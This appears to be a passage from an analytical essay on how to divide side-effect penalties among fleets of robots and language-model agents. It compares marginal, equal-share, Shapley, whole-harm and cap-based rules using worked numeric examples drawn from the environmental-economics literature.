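Even when the robots differ, their shares stay close together. Suppose robot A carries a wide shelf, B and C carry narrow ones, and the corridor is blocked when A and at least one other robot are in it. The penalty for a blocked corridor is 10, the largest possible. With all three inside, only A could clear it alone, so b is 10 for A and 5 for each of the others (ignoring ε). A's penalty is then 5, and B and C get 2.5 each. Marginal penalties would give A the full 10 and the others nothing. In a group of 100 robots, the only one able to prevent the harm alone would be penalised for about 2 per cent of it, and each of the others for about 1 per cent.

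The sum in the formula also includes idle robots. If one more shelf would not make a blockage worse, a robot carrying nothing gets the same share of the penalty as the robots in the corridor. An operator who wants robots to gain by stopping has to exclude idle ones when dividing the penalty.

With that change, identical agents each pay the average share. This helps with the fleet that does 1,000 units of harm once 60 agents act. If all 100 are acting and each gains 8, each pays 10, so agents stop one by one until 59 remain, which is the best outcome. But if each gains 12, none of the 100 stops, even though net value would rise from 200 to 708 if 41 of them did. On the slowing service, average shares leave 90 agents acting at no net benefit.

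In RECON, the size of a penalty matters less than this suggests, because the robots never give up task reward to reduce it. Doubling every penalty would leave their plans unchanged. But a penalty of zero would give a robot no reason to prefer the less harmful of two plans with equal task reward.

### What the robot tests measured

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated underwater robots collecting samples near coral, robots cooking in a kitchen and robots moving shelves in a warehouse, and also tested two real TurtleBots. In every test, they defined harm as a sum of terms of the form β log(αN + 1), where N is the number of robots with some feature, such as a large shelf, reasoning that an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor hardly makes things worse. With α = 1 and a single feature, the marginal penalties of 11 robots would add up to less than 40 per cent of the harm. The tests therefore cover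 only saturating harm and don't show how RECON would perform with congestion or a threshold.

With no penalty, 40.3 per cent of the states that the two real robots encountered were harmful. That share was 38.9 per cent under a modified difference reward and 10.3 per cent under generalised RECON. It was highest, at 46.8 per cent, under a method that rewards robots partly for being considerate. The standard deviations were between 5 and 7 percentage points, so the modified difference reward was indistinguishable from no penalty.

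The drop from 38.9 to 10.3 per cent cannot all be credited to the way RECON divides the penalty. Plain RECON computes penalties from the robots' original plans, so they do not reflect the harm that new plans might cause. Generalised RECON therefore adds a learning step that predicts penalties for unfamiliar situations, and the winning version also trained on the alternative states s′. The modified difference reward had no such step, and the real-robot results omit plain RECON. The comparison is also a poor test of marginal penalties because the formula for the modified difference reward, as printed, subtracts the largest penalty the robot could have caused rather than the penalty that would remain without the robot.

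The simulations are better evidence for the division itself, because plain RECON also did better in them than both other methods, with half the robots changing their plans.

### Shapley shares and blame among language-model agents

Another way to divide a joint penalty is the Shapley value, which averages each agent's contribution over all orders of arrival. In the corridor example, A's arrival blocks the corridor unless A comes first, so A's share is two-thirds of the 10 and the others' shares are a sixth each. For identical agents, the Shapley value is the average share, as *Optimal Utility Design of Greedy Algorithms in Resource Allocation Games* (2022) notes for shared gains.

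Shapley shares thus reflect differences between agents more strongly than RECON does, but calculating them requires knowing the harm done by every possible subset of agents. A group of 100 unlike agents has about 10³⁰ subsets, so Rustagi and Saisubramanian rate the method as unscalable. Applications so far are small. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to trace the effects of an action through other agents, in a grid world with agents assisted by language models and in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

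Shapley shares have the same problem with idle fleets as the average share. When agents produce more together than apart, the Shapley rule gives the best worst-case guarantee among rules of its type, but *Distributed control and game design* (2019) describes the guarantees in this case as very poor. Saturating harm creates the same situation, so an idle fleet with square-root harm and a gain of 12 still wouldn't start.

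Penalizing language-model agents also requires working out which agent did what. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that answered a medical question and lost nine points under the scoring rules for failing to advise clearly against cannabinoid patches. Any one of the agents, or any combination of them, was enough to trigger the penalty. An equal split would take three points from each agent, but the automatic method under study extracted a rule that attributed the penalty to agent B alone, which would take all nine points from B. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) cites evidence that attribution methods with full records of a run identify the decisive failure in only about a third of cases. Equal shares may be safer when attribution is that unreliable.

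Some of the benefit of a penalty may be available without dividing the harm among agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents were asked for "trap" favours, which could damage the work of an absent team. An explicit penalty for side effects reduced the proportion of trap favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the proportion of favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Feedback that identified the code responsible for a broken test seemed to let agents keep helping but choose safer ways to do so.

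### Charging every agent the whole harm

Dividing the total harm among the agents cannot give every agent the right incentive at the margin. An agent that pays a fixed fraction of the total also pays only that fraction of any harm it adds. The economist Bengt Holmström made this point about teams in 1982. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) restates his solution, which is to stop requiring that payments add up to the team's output.

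Applied to harm, this means penalizing every agent in the fleet by the full D(k), whether or not it acts. An agent gets b − D(k) if it acts and −D(k−1) if it stops. The difference is b − [D(k) − D(k−1)], the same as under a marginal penalty, so on the slowing service with a gain of 9, 45 agents act, which is the right number. But each of the 100 agents gets a penalty of 202.5, for a total of 20,250, a hundred times the harm.

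The penalty has to apply to idle agents too. If it applied only to active agents, an agent could avoid all of it by stopping, and only nine would keep acting, giving a net value of 72.9 instead of 202.5.

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, designed a charge of this kind for farm runoff, where a regulator can measure the pollution in a river but not what each farm contributes. Each farm pays

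$$T(x) = t\,(x - \bar{x})$$

where x is the measured pollution, x̄ is a target and t is a rate. A farm receives money when the river is cleaner than the target. Subtracting the target removes most of the excess payment without touching the incentive, but every farm then gets credit for the whole of any improvement, so subsidies can far exceed its value. Segerson also allows a fixed penalty whenever pollution exceeds the target. That can work because weather makes the outcome uncertain, so a cleaner farm always lowers the chance of a penalty somewhat. For a fleet, a fixed penalty for crashing a service works only if each agent has a reasonable chance of being the one that tips it over.

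Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, explains why this charge fails in large groups. Drivers, for example, are so numerous that each would reasonably treat total pollution as fixed, so the tax would not change their behavior. Charging each of n firms for only 1/n of the total reduces the payments, but the tax rate must then be n times as high to have the same effect.

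The payments may also shrink if the regulator raises the rate whenever pollution exceeds the target. Each firm then has a second reason to emit less, which is to lower the future rate, and this reason is stronger when the firm pays for everyone's pollution. Suppose ten firms each emit one unit at the target, and a fixed tax would have to be 10. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and an adjustment speed of 0.048, Karp's formulas give a long-run payment of 4 per firm under the charge on total pollution and 9.04 under a tax on each firm's own emissions. AI agents would respond this way to an operator adjusting λ only if they were few and far-sighted.

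Large payments matter less when the penalty is only a number in a training process. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes language-model agents that train as an organisation, with one collective reward applied to every token that any of them produces. This is the same idea as charging each agent the whole harm. The shared reward is a noisy signal for each agent, because it also depends on the other agents' choices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that uniform credit gives a pivotal message the same weight as a routine one. *Avalon-M1* also penalises runs that use too little of their budget for agents, so its collective reward would be a biased guide to how many agents are worth running.

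Whole-harm charges don't prevent overdetermined harm either. With the step at 60 and all 100 agents acting, an agent gets 8 − 1,000 = −992 if it continues and −1,000 if it stops, so it continues. But the charge changes what the agents would agree to as a group. If 41 of them stopped together, each of the 41 would go from −992 to zero. Under marginal penalties, they would each lose 8 by stopping. So whole-harm charges could help where agents can make agreements, or where one training update changes all the copies at once.

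The next table shows where a fleet of 100 agents ends up under four rules if all the agents act at first and then stop one at a time whenever stopping would make an agent better off.

| Rule | k²/10, gain 9 | 100√k, gain 8 | Step at 60, gain 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal harm | 45 agents | 100 agents | 100 agents |
| Equal share, active agents only | 90 | 0 | 59 |
| Whole harm, all agents | 45 | 100 | 100 |
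| Whole harm, active agents only | 9 | 0 | 59 |
| Best number | 45 | 0 | 59 |

No rule is right in all three columns. The two rules that work for rising harm leave every agent acting in the other fleets, and the two that get those fleets to stop do badly on the slowing service. Of the rules that charge only active agents, the equal share is also the safer. At a gain of 12 with square-root harm, it correctly leaves all 100 agents acting, while charging each active agent the whole harm would shut the fleet down.

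### Fixed prices and caps

An operator can limit how many agents may act instead of charging them. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked when a regulator that must choose one fixed number should set a price and when it should set a quantity. The choice would make no difference if the regulator knew every cost and benefit, but Weitzman assumed that it doesn't know the firms' costs exactly and can't change the number for a while.

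In terms of a fleet, let h be the slope of the marginal harm curve, and let g be how steeply the gain from one more agent falls as more of them act. If σ² is the variance of the operator's error about that gain, the advantage of a fixed price over a cap is approximately

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2g^2}\,(g - h)$$

A price is better than a cap when g is larger than h, and worse when h is larger. When marginal harm is steep, a small error in the number of agents matters a lot, and a cap controls that number directly. When marginal harm is nearly flat, a price equal to it lets agents with large gains act and keeps the others out.

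Identical agents are an extreme case, because g is zero. Suppose each agent on the slowing service gains either 7 or 11, with equal probability, and the operator must choose a rule before finding out which.

| Rule | Gain of 7 | Gain of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of 9 | 0 agents, net value 0 | 100 agents, net value 100 |
| Cap of 45 agents | 45 agents, 112.5 | 45 agents, 292.5 |
| Penalty equal to current marginal harm | 35 agents, 122.5 | 55 agents, 302.5 |

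The cap falls only 10 short of the best result in both cases, whereas the fee admits either every agent or none. If harm were linear at 10 per agent, the fee would work better than the cap, because a fee of 10 would correctly admit no agents at a gain of 7 and all of them at a gain of 11.

Weitzman adds that prices do better when there are many producers with independent costs, because a price screens out the high-cost ones. Producers whose costs are perfectly correlated count as a single producer. Copies of one model doing the same kind of work probably have closely correlated costs, so prices may not have this advantage for a large fleet. He also observes that companies almost never use internal prices to allocate their own resources, even though economists favor them.

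### Charges that follow the harm

The last row of the table comes from *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell's (2002) reply to Weitzman. They argue that caps can outperform prices only because Weitzman required the price to be a single fixed rate. A regulator who knows the harm schedule can announce a charge that rises with marginal harm, and a firm that knows its own costs will then choose the right amount. A cap is equivalent to charging nothing up to the limit and a prohibitive amount above it, and there is little reason to expect harm to have that shape. If the regulator is unsure of the harm, it can charge the expected harm at each level. An exact marginal penalty already rises with the number of agents in this way, so Weitzman's case against prices applies to flat fees but not to impact penalties that the operator keeps up to date.

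The argument is simplest for a single firm. Kaplow and Shavell admit that with many firms, the correct rate for each depends on what the others do, which no firm knows when it decides. They expect firms to learn to predict the rate after a modest number of periods, much as firms predict input prices. Alternatively, the regulator can announce a rate for each period based on the previous period.

Identical copies could make this second method unstable. If 45 agents act in one hour on the slowing service, the operator announces a rate of 8.9 for the next hour. Each of the 100 agents gains 9 by acting, which is more than the rate, so they all act. The rate then rises to 19.9, and they all stop. It falls to about zero, and they all start again. Firms with different costs would not all start and stop at once. A fleet could avoid the problem by admitting agents one at a time and charging each the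 current rate.

Kaplow and Shavell also describe a scheme that solves the timing problem with tradable permits. Each permit has its own usage fee, equal to the harm that the corresponding unit adds. On the slowing service, the first permit would have a fee of 0.1, the 45th a fee of 8.9, and the 46th a fee of 9.1, which no agent with a gain of 9 would pay. So 45 agents act, and the fees add up to 202.5, exactly the harm. (Agents also bid for the cheaper permits, so each still pays about 8.9 in all, and the rest goes to whoever sells the permits.)

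This scheme depends on each additional agent adding more harm than the last. If harm instead grows with the square root of the number of agents, later permits cost less, so agents that each gain 8 would use permits 40 to 100 and ignore the first 39. Those 61 agents would gain 488 in total and do 781 in harm.

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, disputes the general superiority of charges by changing the regulator's aim to getting the best result in the worst case. The regulator knows the average harm per unit of consumption but not who does the most harm. The optimal policy is then a ceiling on consumption, even if the regulator can use any schedule of prices, because a tax might drive away harmless users and leave the harmful ones. If the regulator also knows whether the keenest users tend to do more harm or less, a uniform tax can be best. An appendix shows that quantities are also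 preferable under Weitzman's kind of uncertainty.

Kaplow and Shavell minimise expected cost, so the two results are compatible. An operator who mostly fears a rare disaster has some reason to prefer Kang's result. But total harm in Kang's main model is proportional to each person's consumption, so the model is more useful for fleets of agents that differ from one another than for harm that is nonlinear.

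### Caps on threshold harm

The case for a cap is strongest when harm has a threshold. Weitzman gives the example of the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and says it isn't worthwhile to "fool around" with prices in such situations. In the example with a step at 60 agents, a gate that admits only 59 prevents all 1,000 of harm. It also works when all 100 agents are already acting, because it removes 41 of them at once.

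A charge that follows the harm schedule can do this only if it falls on someone who controls the whole fleet. For separate agents, the charge is the same as the marginal penalty, which is zero when 100 are acting. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote that step-by-step adjustment may reach only a local optimum if the harm schedule is not convex.

But the cap ignores how much the work is worth. Admitting 59 agents is best as long as each gains less than about 24.4. If each gains 30, it is better to accept the crash and run all 100, for a net value of 2,000 instead of 1,770. A regulator would not discover this from the cap. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a regulator learns nothing about firms' costs from quantities it has dictated, but does learn from how firms respond to a charge.

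A cap also has to apply to the total. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes ceilings on how much agency developers may build into a system, which it compares to emission standards. Such a ceiling limits each agent but not the number of agents, so permitted agents could still cross a threshold together. Tradable permits can have the same gap. *AI Cap-and-Trade* explains that the most common way to hand out free emission allowances ties them to a company's output and an efficiency benchmark. This rewards companies that pollute less per unit but does not limit output. Allowances based on a shrinking fraction of past emissions do limit the total.

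Permits have a further advantage when each additional cut in pollution is cheaper than the last. *Second-Best Environmental Policy and Nonconvexities* finds that taxes can then give firms the wrong incentives while tradable permits do not. A fleet might be in this position if most of the cost of cutting back is a one-time redesign of the work.

### When the operator has the wrong curve

Suppose an operator measures the harm, assumes that it grows in proportion to the number of agents, and charges each agent a flat fee equal to the measured harm per agent. The table shows the results of measuring the harm in a pilot with ten agents and of measuring it with all 100.

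| True harm and gain | Best result | Fee from 10 agents | Fee from 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| k²/10, gain 9 | 45 agents, net value 202.5 | Fee 1: 100 agents, −100 | Fee 10: 0 agents, 0 |
| 100√k, gain 12 | 100 agents, 200 | Fee 31.6: 0 agents, 0 | Fee 10: 100 agents, 200 |
| Step at 60, gain 8 | 59 agents, 472 | No fee: 100 agents, −200 | Fee 10: 0 agents, 0 |

The pilot underestimates rising harm and overestimates saturating harm. Measuring the full fleet corrects the overestimate, because the choice between running all the agents and running none depends on the average harm. It doesn't fix the case of the slowing service, where every flat fee admits all the agents or none. There, an operator who believes that harm is linear also chooses the wrong kind of charge. Faivre and Cen note that, in general, a tax that underestimates the marginal cost of harm leaves some of the harm unpriced.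 In the first and third rows, this harm comes to 1,000.

Smaller errors do much less damage when the harm curve is smooth. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which studies a tax on automation, finds that the loss grows with the square of the gap between private and social incentives, so a tax near the optimum brings most of the benefit even if it is imprecise. The slowing service behaves similarly under marginal penalties. If the operator overestimates harm by 10 per cent everywhere, 41 agents act instead of 45 and net value falls by only 1.6. An error of 20 per cent lowers it by 4.9.

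When harm jumps at a threshold, setting the cap slightly too high can be worse than setting it much too low. With the step at 60 agents, lowering the cap from 59 to 50 loses 72, while raising it to 60 loses 992. If the operator knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 70, each agent admitted beyond 49 adds about 48 to the expected harm and only 8 to the benefit, so the best cap is 49. Admitting agents within the range would be worthwhile only if the range covered more than 125 possible values.
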